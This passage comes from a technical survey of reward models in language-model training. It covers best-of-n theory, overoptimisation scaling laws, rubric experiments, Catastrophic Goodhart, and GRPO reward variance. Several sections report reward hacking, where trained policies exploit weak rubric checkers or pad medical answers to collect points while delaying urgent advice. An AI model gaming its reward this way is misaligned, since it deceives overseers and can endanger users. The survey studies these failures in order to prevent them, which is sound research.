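provided n is at least a constant times C · log(1/ε). The first term falls as n grows, because more samples make it more likely that one of them is as good as π\*'s responses. The second grows, because best-of-n can make any response up to n times as likely as it was under the reference policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average error over the selected responses can then be up to √n times the root mean squared error ε.

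With the best n, the loss shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. Huang and colleagues prove that on some problems no choice of n does better, while a more cautious method achieves a loss proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001, the two losses are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants. However, if π\*(y)/π₀(y) stays below a moderate limit for every response, not just on average, tuned best-of-n also achieves a loss proportional to ε, up to a logarithmic factor. The policy that picks evenly from the best 1% meets this condition.

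Sriraman and Block assume a small pairwise error, ε′, and measure the loss in win rate against the reference policy. For any number M, let E(M) be the part of π\*'s probability that exceeds M times the reference policy's. The loss in win rate from best-of-n is at most a constant times

n · ε′ · log(1/ε′) + E(n / log(1/ε′))

They also prove that, for any selection method, there is a problem on which it loses at least a constant times the smallest value of M · ε′ + E(M). Tuned best-of-n matches this lower bound up to a logarithmic factor, so they call it optimal.

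Both guarantees require very accurate reward models. If π\* picks evenly from the best 1% and the pairwise error is 0.01%, Sriraman and Block's proof limits the loss to about 10 percentage points of win rate at n = 920. If the pairwise error is 25%, the limit exceeds 100 points at n = 4, so it guarantees nothing. The theorems describe how worst-case loss behaves as errors become small, so they are poor guides to the loss a developer should expect from today's reward models.

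### Why the theorems do not contradict each other

The two papers assume different errors and measure different losses. If no two responses tie, the win rate against the reference policy is the average quantile of the selected responses in true quality. Moving from the 99th percentile to the 99.9th therefore adds only 0.9 percentage points to the win rate, even if the better response is worth a hundred times as much. Sriraman and Block explain that the hard cases for expected reward depend on a small set of unlikely responses with high rewards, which barely affects the win rate. When every response is either right or wrong, win rate and expected reward are equivalent, and tuned best-of-n is optimal for both.

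An example shows how far the two measures can diverge. Suppose the best 0.1% of responses solve a hard problem and are worth 1, while all the others fail and are worth between 0 and 0.01. The reward model ranks the responses correctly, except that it places the second-best 0.1% above the best 0.1%. Only two in a million random pairs contain one response from each of these groups, so the pairwise error is 0.0002%.

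Best-of-n is most likely to solve the problem when n is about 693, but even then it succeeds only 25% of the time, because half of its picks are failures that the reward model placed at the top. Its average reward is about 0.26, compared with 1 for a perfect policy, which always picks from the best 0.1% of responses. Yet it beats a random response 99.8% of the time, almost as often as the perfect policy (99.95%), so win rate doesn't show how often it fails at the task.

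A small pairwise error therefore can't guarantee a high expected reward, even when no reward exceeds 1. Sriraman and Block's proof of this, described earlier, relied on unbounded rewards. The mean squared error in this example is also small, at about 0.002. But √n · ε is already above 1 at n = 693, so the bound from Huang and colleagues does not falsely guarantee a high expected reward.

Sriraman and Block defend win rate as the more natural goal because developers usually observe comparisons and never the true reward. Their argument is reasonable for everyday conversation, where the best answer in a thousand is probably only a little better than the tenth best. It is much less convincing for writing a hard proof or finding a security flaw, where only one response in a thousand may be useful. Average ranking quality is therefore a much better guide for conversation than for these harder tasks.

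### More cautious ways to select

Both papers find that best-of-n can get worse when n is too large, and each proposes a remedy. Sriraman and Block rank the n samples and return a random one from the top 1/M. With M = 10, that is the top 10%, however many samples there are. Like best-of-n, the method uses only the order of the scores. In the first example, where the top 1% of scores belonged to worthless responses, its average reward approaches 0.85 as n grows, whereas best-of-n never exceeds 0.81 and eventually falls to zero.

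The method from Huang and colleagues also uses the gaps. It sets a threshold and accepts responses above it with a probability proportional to how far they exceed it. The method achieves the best possible rate for expected reward, and for a fixed setting its guarantee doesn't get worse as n grows. Sriraman and Block prove that this method can do much worse than theirs on win rate. They also note that in Huang and colleagues' experiments, a well-tuned best-of-n mostly gave better results or needed fewer samples.

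A third option is soft best-of-n, which picks among the samples with probabilities proportional to exp(λ · score). The choice is nearly random when λ is small and becomes ordinary best-of-n when λ is large. Khalaf and colleagues tested it on 60,000 responses to one prompt, using a reward model they had altered so that higher scores went with worse responses within the top 5% of scores. From about n = 50, choosing the best λ gave roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. On PPE, Gui and colleagues compared their limit on n with a version of soft best-of-n that uses ranks instead of scores. Over the six pairs with poor top responses, both methods raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points compared with best-of-32.

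Choosing λ or a limit on n in this way requires a sample of responses with known true rewards, which some methods try to do without. Yano and colleagues fit two normal curves to the scores as they come in, treat the curve with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers, and stop near the estimated n\*. With a reward model that was especially prone to such failures, this saved computing time and improved accuracy on the problems where best-of-n declined. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimate how heavy the upper tail of the scores is, then select much as best-of-n does when the tail is light and more cautiously when it is heavy. They report gains over fixed strategies in mathematics, multiple-choice reasoning and human preferences.

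A heavy upper tail of scores may consist of excellent responses or overrated ones, which is a problem for any method that uses only scores. Yano and colleagues point out that best-of-n can keep improving with heavy-tailed scores if correct answers dominate the tail. In the PPE test, a simple measure of the spread of the top scores had an AUC of 0.355 for predicting where a limit on n would help, which is worse than guessing. Gui and colleagues could not run Best-of-Tails itself on that data because it needs scores on a normalised scale, which PPE doesn't provide.

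## Overoptimisation and errors among the best responses

A reward model's mistakes near the top of its ranking affect best-of-n only if n is large enough for the misjudged responses to appear in the sample. With enough training, reinforcement learning can make such a response common even if the reference policy would write it only once in a million attempts. True reward therefore often rises at first and then falls, while the reward model's score keeps rising.

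### How true reward rises and falls

Measuring this with human labellers would take far more judgements than most researchers can pay for. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the labellers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels, and optimised a policy against each one.

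They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Two formulas fitted the gain in true reward:

best-of-n: gain = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d · (a − b · log d)

Here a sets the early gain, and b sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce it. The gain peaks at 50% of the distance at which it returns to zero under the first formula, and at 37% under the second. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then found that it also predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold very close to zero distance, where its slope becomes infinite.

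Larger reward models gave higher peaks. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient a was almost the same for every size and b fell smoothly as size increased, so a larger reward model mainly delayed the decline. More comparisons also helped, though less regularly. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones made no difference.

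In theory, best-of-n and PPO should behave alike. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) notes that for bounded rewards and under some regularity conditions, best-of-n comes close to the best policy for a given KL divergence. In practice, Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. They also found that a KL penalty acted only as early stopping and didn't raise the true reward at a given KL divergence, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

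If each score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, true reward would still rise, but more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in true reward to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, a policy may learn to write answers far longer than anyone wants.

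Later work has confirmed the general pattern. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used the same simulated setup and found that combining several reward models reduces overoptimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model, also shows a rise and fall.

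Aouad and colleagues also filled a gap that Gao and colleagues had left, by working out how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons M. The best of m draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean, and M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses. If σ is the standard deviation of true reward and K the KL divergence allowed, the gain is therefore at most

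σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the chance that a given response is a possible answer to the new prompt. With few comparisons, allowing more KL divergence achieves nothing. With a small K, more comparisons achieve nothing.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, varying the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The peak gain grew far more slowly than M or √M. When the labels had no noise, a curve in √(log M) fitted best, though one in log M fitted almost as well. When the labels were noisy, the log M curve fitted slightly better for the smallest reward model. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only 40%.

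There are two reasons for caution. First, in the theory, comparing some responses gives no information about others, but real reward models are useful because they generalise to responses that were never compared. Second, the experiment increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Part of the improvement may have come from the greater variety of prompts.

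### The argument that only the top matters

These results suggest an argument for concentrating on the best responses:

1. Optimisation moves probability towards responses with high scores.
2. Once it has done so, errors among low-scoring responses rarely affect what the policy writes.
3. A developer should therefore spend the labelling budget on telling excellent responses apart.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, turn this into a theorem. They describe a reward model's errors by a function f that converts the true reward of a response into its score. They measure true reward as a response's quantile among the reference policy's responses, and assume that the scores are also evenly spread from 0 to 1. The optimal policy under a KL penalty with strength β then has an average true reward of

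∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) · exp(u/β) du / (β · (exp(1/β) − 1))

where f⁻¹(u) is the true reward of a response that scores u. The weight exp(u/β) grows exponentially with the score. At β = 0.1, a response with a score of 1 counts 2.7 times as much as one with a score of 0.9, and about 22,000 times as much as one with a score of 0. The KL divergence doesn't depend on f. It is 1.3 at β = 0.1 and 3.6 at β = 0.01, about the same as for best-of-9 and best-of-100.

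The table applies the formula to four reward models. Without any optimisation, the average true reward would be 0.5.

| What the reward model gets wrong | Pairs in the right order | Average true reward, β = 0.1 | Average true reward, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 0.900 | 0.990 |
| Reverses the worst 10% | 99% | 0.900 | 0.990 |
| Reverses the best 10% | 99% | 0.890 | 0.910 |
| Reverses the worst 90% | 19% | 0.642 | 0.990 |

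Pairwise accuracy is a poor guide to how well a reward model works under optimisation in this setting. Reversing the ranking of the best 10% of responses lowers performance by 0.08 at β = 0.01, while reversing the worst 10% does no measurable harm, even though pairwise accuracy is the same in both cases. A reward model that ranks only the best tenth correctly gets fewer than one pair in five right, yet strong optimisation against it does as well as against a perfect reward model.

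Reversing the best 10% also produces overoptimisation, but only a mild case. As β falls, the average true reward peaks at about 0.925 and then declines towards 0.9. It can't go lower, because the reward model overrates only responses in the best 10%.

That follows from the assumptions. The scores have the same distribution as the true rewards, so no response can have an extreme score. The score also depends only on true reward, so two equally good responses always get the same score. A real reward model that favours long answers would score the longer of the two higher, and its top responses would be a mixture of good answers and long ones.

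### The rubric experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by improving rubrics. GPT-4.1 drafted a rubric for each prompt, then added or refined criteria to distinguish between a pair of responses. The "good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" pairs from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the iterative versions, each round used the two responses that scored highest under the current rubric. The most diverse version drew on 16 responses per prompt from several strong models.

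They then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B-Base, by reinforcement learning on the rubric scores. GPT-4.1 compared the trained model's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a version that had already been trained beyond the base model. The table gives win rates in percent. The first two columns cover general prompts, and those in the second come from LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots.

| Training | General | LMArena | Health | Finance |
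|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 4.1 | 10.8 | 5.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.9 | 29.6 | 25.8 | 26.0 |
| Initial rubrics | 31.3 | 29.7 | 21.7 | 37.2 |
| One good pair | 33.5 | 32.8 | 22.4 | 39.1 |
| One great pair | 36.8 | 33.1 | 26.5 | 42.2 |
| Four great pairs | 38.7 | 34.7 | 31.4 | 48.9 |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 39.7 | 35.1 | 34.4 | 49.6 |

The supervised baseline imitated two Gemini 2.5 Pro responses per prompt. On the general prompts, it achieved most of the improvement. It beat reinforcement learning with the initial rubrics in the first column and in health, and the two nearly tied on LMArena. Reinforcement learning with the best rubrics beat the baseline everywhere, by about 4 to 24 percentage points.

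Comparing one good pair with one great pair is the fairest test of the argument, because only the quality of the responses differs. Great pairs led to win rates 0.3 to 4.1 points higher. With 1,000 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so each difference is suggestive but not conclusive. Going from one pair to four produced larger gains, but the rubric also went through more rounds of improvement.

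Zhang and colleagues also measured how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on pairs of stronger responses and pairs of weaker ones. One great pair raised agreement on the stronger responses to 45.8%, against 42.2% for one good pair, while the good pair did slightly better on the weaker ones, which supports the argument. (The figures are low partly because ties count as errors.) However, accuracy on strong responses can't be the whole explanation, because the four diverse pairs produced the best policies despite being slightly less accurate there than the four ordinary great pairs, at 47.9% against 49.2%. The diverse pairs were slightly more accurate on weak responses.

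In longer training runs on health and finance, policies trained with the initial rubrics or a single pair peaked early and then got worse. The iteratively improved rubrics delayed this decline but didn't prevent it.

### The top moves as the policy improves

Suppose a trained policy writes only responses as good as the best 1% of the reference policy's. A response at the reference policy's 99.5th percentile used to be outstanding and is now average. The developer has to keep labelling top responses, because better ones keep appearing that no labeller has compared.

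Ranking ordinary responses correctly matters too. In the first table, the reward model that reverses the order of the worst 90% of responses is harmless at β = 0.01 but reduces the average true reward from 0.900 to 0.642 at β = 0.1. Errors among ordinary responses can also slow learning, since a policy has to improve on those responses before it writes excellent ones.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in Anthropic's reward models, which became less accurate when both responses in a pair had high scores. The paper gives three reasons: sophisticated answers are harder to tell apart, the training data contained few of them, and two high-scoring responses tend to be close in quality. More labels for high-scoring responses would directly correct only the lack of data.

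They therefore used their latest policies to generate new responses for labellers to compare, and retrained the reward model and the policy about once a week for five weeks. The final reward model predicted 74% of choices between responses from the original model, 70% when best-of-n had selected the responses, and 67% when they came from the newer policies. In a controlled test, they trained one policy with 44,000 comparisons from the original model and another with the same number split equally among all three kinds. Labellers clearly preferred the second policy.

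An earlier failure also supports collecting data on the best responses. Labellers for harmlessness had picked the more harmful of two responses, so the data contained many examples of what to avoid but little about how to answer a sensitive question well. As a result, some policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

Gao and colleagues' formula predicts how much repeated collection should help. If a policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, and a and b stay the same, the total gain is

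k · (d/k) · (a − b · log(d/k)) = d · (a − b · log d + b · log k)

The extra gain is b · d · log k, so each round should add less than the one before. Log k rises by 0.69 from one round to two, 0.41 from two to three and 0.29 from three to four.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with small models and a simulated true reward. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but improvements levelled off after about three rounds and some overoptimisation remained. Restarting each round from the original policy was the safest choice, because a policy that had learned to exploit a reward model often failed to recover.

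Their results also bear on whether a developer should keep older comparisons, which mostly involve worse responses. Training on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but it also used more data. When they kept the amount of data constant, a mixture of old and new comparisons did slightly better than the newest ones alone, so the results don't support discarding comparisons between worse responses.

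### Poor responses at the top

The argument for concentrating on the top does not distinguish between two mistakes a reward model can make. The model may rank an excellent response above a slightly better one, or it may rank a terrible response above both. A model that reverses the order of the best 10% of responses makes only the first mistake.

Suppose instead that the reward model swaps the best 0.25% of responses with the worst 0.25% and gets the rest right. About 99% of pairs are still in the right order, as with the reversal. But Zhang and colleagues' formula gives an average true reward of 0.875 at β = 0.1 and 0.769 at β = 0.01, compared with 0.890 and 0.910 for the reversal. As β falls further, the average for the swap approaches zero.

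When a reward model gives a terrible response a top score, the error is at the top of its own ranking, but it happens because the model fails to recognise a response from the bottom of the true ranking. Reversing the worst 90% did so little harm at β = 0.01 because that reward model still ranked all of those responses below the best tenth, even though it had their order wrong. A developer who only wants to find the best responses still has to train the reward model to recognise every kind of bad response that the policy might learn to write.

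Such a response can be rare at first. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses. Two make up 49% each of the reference policy's output and are acceptable with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third makes up 2% and is acceptable with a probability of only 0.4, but its score is 0.64, compared with 0.54 and 0.36 for the first two. Optimising these scores with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 raises average acceptability from 0.74 to 0.82, because the first response becomes more common and the second less common. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.02, the third response makes up about 86% of the output and average acceptability falls to 0.47.

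Experiments with rubrics show similar failures. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on medical and science questions, using a language model to check each criterion. They then had three stronger models recheck the criteria that the checker marked as newly satisfied. With a weak checker, all three rejected 39% of these medical criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With a stronger checker, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

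A better checker didn't solve the whole problem. The strong models preferred the trained policy when they judged answers using the rubric, but preferred the original model when they judged overall quality without it. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. The rubrics rewarded useful content but didn't cover important faults, so finer distinctions between excellent answers wouldn't necessarily have helped.

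*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces a related failure to scoring answers by adding up criteria. A medical answer can miss the one decision that matters and make up the points with advice nobody asked for. In one case, the policy's answer to an emergency didn't mention calling 911 until 2,165 characters in. Grouping the same criteria so that an answer had to meet several at once recovered about a third of the lost quality, while shortening the answers recovered almost none.

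### When a KL penalty is not enough

Developers rely partly on the KL penalty to keep rare, overrated responses rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential. (The name refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

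Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, so that one response in a billion has an error above 1,000. If a policy gave such responses a total probability of 1% and otherwise behaved as before, its average score would rise by at least about 10 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.15. Giving a total probability of 0.01% to responses with errors above 100,000 would raise the score by about as much, with a KL divergence of only 0.0024. The policy can therefore raise its score by any amount with almost no KL divergence and almost no change in true reward.

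With an exponential tail, where the chance of an error above t is exp(−t), the same 10 points would require a KL divergence of about 10 in both cases. Extreme errors are then so rare that a policy needs a large KL divergence to make them common. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors and true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and true reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as the penalty is relaxed.

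They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. They also searched for text that one of the models would score extremely highly. The highest-scoring text they found was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 points. This is reassuring, but the search covered a tiny part of all possible text.

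Limiting the score also removes heavy tails, so rubric scores between 0 and 1 can't have them. But the rubric experiments show that policies can exploit bounded scores too. Kwa and colleagues point out that a limit can itself cause errors when the true reward is heavy-tailed. For instance, a trading system with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

If the tested reward models have light tails, heavy-tailed errors probably don't explain the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on true reward. The earlier best-of-n example with normal errors, whose standard deviation is 1 for good responses and 1.5 for bad ones, shows how this can lower true reward. The KL-penalised optimum multiplies the total probability of a group with true reward v (1 for good responses, 0 for bad ones) and error variance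 s² by a factor proportional to

exp(v/β + s²/(2β²))

The first term matters more when β is large, so good responses gain, but the variance dominates when β is small. The share of good responses rises from 50% without optimisation to 60% at β = 1.25, then falls to 38% at β = 0.5 and to 0.2% at β = 0.25. Gui and colleagues found the same reversal in best-of-n when errors were largest for the worst responses. In this example, a developer could prevent the reversal by making the scores of bad responses less erratic, without learning anything new about the order of the good ones.

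## What policy-gradient training takes from a reward model

The formula for the KL-penalised optimum describes the policy that reinforcement learning reaches if it runs long enough. Developers usually stop after a few passes through the prompts, so the result also depends on how quickly training changes the policy and in which direction it starts. A reward model that would eventually lead to an excellent policy may hardly change the initial one before training stops.

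### The update

In the simplest kind of policy, each response has one adjustable number, its logit, and its probability is proportional to exp(logit). Policy-gradient training changes the logit of response y at the rate

π(y) · (r(y) − average score)

where the average is over the policy's own responses. The difference in brackets is the response's advantage. The factor π(y) reflects how training works in practice: the policy writes responses, and each one that appears gets a push in proportion to its advantage. A response that appears once in a thousand attempts gets few pushes.

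The earlier example had three responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%. The table shows the first update under two reward models that rank the responses in the same order.

| Response | Score, model X | Advantage | Change in logit | Score, model Y | Advantage | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.40 | −0.28 | 0 | −0.18 | −0.12 |
| B | 1 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.1 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
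| C | 3 | 2.60 | 0.13 | 3 | 2.83 | 0.14 |

Best-of-n would give identical results with X and Y. But in policy-gradient training, B's logit falls at first under Y, whereas under X it rises slightly faster than C's because the policy samples B five times as often. The optimal policy for X at β = 1 raises the odds of C over B by a factor of 7.4, so training with X starts by moving these odds in the wrong direction. The KL penalty doesn't affect this first step because its gradient is zero while the policy still equals the reference policy.

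### What normalisation removes

Many developers now use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek R1. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores, or multiplying them all by a positive number, therefore doesn't change the normalised scores.

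Normalisation preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. If a group contains A, B and C once each, their normalised advantages are −1.07, −0.27 and 1.34 under X, and −0.74, −0.67 and 1.41 under Y. But in a group of two, the advantages are always 1 and −1, however far apart the scores are, so GRPO uses only their order.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation also changes how much each prompt counts. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) calculate that when answers are simply right or wrong, the update for a prompt is proportional to the standard deviation if the algorithm divides by it, and to its square if it doesn't. With eight answers, an even split therefore counts 1.5 times as much as a single right answer with the division, and 2.3 times as much without it. A group whose answers are all right or all wrong contributes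 nothing to the update. Bay and Yearick estimate that this would happen to 44% of groups of eight on a dataset of 215,608 mathematics problems.

Learning only from mixed groups, which contain both right and wrong answers, biases the estimated advantages. If a policy solves a problem 95% of the time, a right answer has a true advantage of 0.05, but its estimated advantage in mixed groups of eight averages about 0.15 before division by the group's standard deviation. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that this division rescales the bias without removing it.

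Learned reward models seldom give exactly equal scores, but the scores in a group may differ only by noise. Dividing by their tiny standard deviation then makes the noise as large as a real difference on another prompt.

### When the scores barely differ

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) studies what happens without such a division. It defines reward variance as the variance of the scores a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt. If all the common responses have nearly the same score, every product of probability and advantage is close to zero, even if the reward model ranks the responses perfectly.

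Their first theorem gives a minimum time for raising the average reward by a fixed amount. This minimum is proportional to 1/(reward variance)^(1/3), so it is ten times longer when the variance is 1,000 times smaller. The limit applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score. The proof shows that low variance makes both the gradient and its rate of change small, so training starts slowly and can't speed up quickly. High variance removes this obstacle but doesn't guarantee fast progress.

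The second theorem shows that for any starting policy, one reward model can rank all responses perfectly but train the policy arbitrarily slowly, and another can get almost every pair wrong but train it quickly. The slow one gives nearly the same score to all the responses that the policy is likely to write. The fast one scores one excellent response far above the rest and ranks the rest in reverse order. With five responses it would get 40% of pairs right, like Model 1 in the earlier example, which also ranked the best response first. Pairwise accuracy can therefore be a poor guide, but the fast reward model still has to give an excellent response the highest score. For best-of-n, by contrast, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfect order is always optimal.

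They prove in their third theorem that the better of two reward models can depend on the policy. Suppose responses P and Q are both excellent, and one reward model rewards only P while the other rewards only Q. A policy that often writes P but almost never writes Q will learn quickly from the first and hardly at all from the second.

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They made a sixth by dividing the true reward's scores by 1,000 on half the prompts, which left the ranking of responses to each prompt unchanged. The table leaves out two of the mixtures.

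| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| Perfect order, shrunken scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the reward model that ranked responses perfectly but had shrunken scores raised true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model worked better than training on the true reward, but with longer training the gains from learned reward models levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed. Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy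 on the policy's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

The slow progress with a perfectly ranking reward model depends on the training algorithm. Razin and colleagues used RLOO, which subtracts the average score of the other responses to the prompt from each response's score but doesn't divide by the scores' standard deviation. Shrinking the scores on half the prompts therefore left almost no training signal on those prompts. GRPO does divide by the standard deviation, which would have largely undone the shrinking.

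The correlation of 0.83 was also the highest of four. It fell to 0.41 with a smaller Pythia model, to 0.39 when another reward model supplied the true reward, and to 0.26 when the smaller policy had first learned from UltraFeedback responses. In the same experiments, reward variance correlated at 0.66 to 0.98 with the rise in the score used for training. So reward variance predicts how fast the reward model's score will rise much better than it predicts whether the policy will improve.

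The next table gives the gain in true reward when they trained three policies with four public reward models.

| Policy | RM-Gemma-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.108 | 0.173 | 0.148 | 0.176 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.274 | 0.320 | 0.278 | 0.280 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.101 | 0.097 | 0.124 | 0.105 |

A different reward model worked best for training each policy, although the top two were practically tied for Pythia. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for all three policies, and training with it produced the largest rise in its own score. But it was never the best reward model to train with, and it ordered only 64–68% of the policies' responses correctly, against 70–76% for the others.

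Razin and colleagues repeated this test with GRPO and again found that the best teacher varied, though the four gains for the fine-tuned Llama model were too close to tell apart. They describe sampling two responses per prompt. If the GRPO runs also did this, dividing by the standard deviation would have removed differences in the size of the score gaps, so the remaining differences between teachers would have to come mainly from how they ordered the responses.

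### Widening the gaps

Multiplying every score by 10 raises the reward variance a hundredfold, but it also amplifies the noise in the sampled updates. In preliminary tests, Razin and colleagues found that such rescaling did not change the pattern of results. Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, change the spacing between scores instead. For each group of responses, they maximize the variance of the scores while keeping the same average, staying within fixed limits and not reversing the order of any two responses.

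Yang and colleagues prove that the solution sets the highest scores in the group to the upper limit and the lowest to the lower limit, with at most one other value in between. Four equally likely responses with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 would get 1, 1, 0 and 0. They report that this makes GRPO training significantly more efficient. However, the top two responses in the example now have the same score, as do the bottom two, so this group no longer teaches the policy to prefer the best response to the second best, or the third to the fourth.

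### Errors that do no harm and errors that help

Reward variance describes all the scores together. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) instead work out how a wrong score for one response affects training. They find two kinds of error that are usually harmless.

The first is a wrong score that is still below the policy's average. The response has a negative advantage, so its logit falls, and how far below the average it scores matters little. In their model the average score never falls during training, so a response that starts below the average stays below it. The error does matter if the response is the best one, because the policy needs to learn it.

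The second is a wrong score for a response the policy is very unlikely to write. Shang and colleagues prove that, for a limited time, training on the wrong score leads to nearly the same policy as training on the true reward. But the longer training runs, the less likely the response must be for the error to count as harmless. This probability threshold shrinks exponentially with training time, and in the simplest version of their model, each extra unit of time divides it by about 22,000. The result is therefore compatible with overoptimisation, which sets in after longer training.

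A reward model's error can even help training if it lowers the score of a mediocre response that the policy is likely to produce. Shang and colleagues illustrate this with one excellent response, one mediocre response and three bad ones. The table compares the first update under the true reward with the first update under a reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre response as low as the bad ones.

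| Response | Starting probability | True reward | Change in logit | Score with the error | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 5% | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | 0.8 | 0.40 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Each bad one | 15% | −1 | −0.15 | −1 | −0.015 |

Under the true reward, the mediocre response's logit rises eight times as fast as the excellent one's. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so the excellent response becomes less likely even though its logit also rises. By the time the mediocre response makes up 90% of the output, the excellent one has fallen from 5% to about 2%.

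The policy then stalls. When it produces almost nothing but the mediocre response, its average score is close to 0.8. The excellent response still has an advantage of about 0.2, but it appears so rarely that its logit hardly moves. If it makes up 1% of the output and the mediocre response makes up the rest, its logit rises only a twenty-fifth as fast as at the start. With the scoring error, the excellent response is the only one with a positive advantage, so its probability rises from the beginning.

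Reward variance starts at 0.82 under the true reward and only 0.19 with the error, yet the policy learns faster with the error. Low starting variance therefore doesn't explain the stall. The variance under the true reward collapses later, as the policy concentrates on one response. A developer who compared only starting variances would choose the true reward, which leads to slower learning.

Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the excellent response is rare enough. If that response has starting probability p, reaching a high true reward takes time of at least order p^(−14/13) when training on the true reward, and at most order p^(−1) when training with the error. Because the exponents are close, making the excellent response 8,192 times rarer only doubles the guaranteed ratio between the two times. The actual ratio may grow faster, since the first figure is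 only a lower bound.

The result also depends on how similar the responses are, because training a language model to write one response makes similar responses more likely too. If the excellent and mediocre responses have opposing features, the stall gets worse and the policy may never reach the excellent one. If they are very similar, the policy may need credit for the mediocre response to reach the excellent one. A proof that is sound except for a gap may therefore deserve partial credit, while a fluent answer that avoids the question may not.

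The same mechanism makes some errors harmful even without overoptimisation. If a reward model gives 0.8 to a likely response whose true reward is −1, the policy can keep producing that response for a long time, even though the excellent response still scores highest. Top-1 accuracy would not reveal this error.

### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues used these results to adjust the standard accuracy measure, which counts an error whenever a rejected response scores at least as high as the preferred one. Their harm-aware accuracy ignores the error if all the rejected responses score below the policy's average, which they estimated from ten sampled responses per prompt. Suppose the preferred response scores 0.5, the rejected one scores 1, and the policy's average is 2. Training won't raise the probability of either response, so the error doesn't count.

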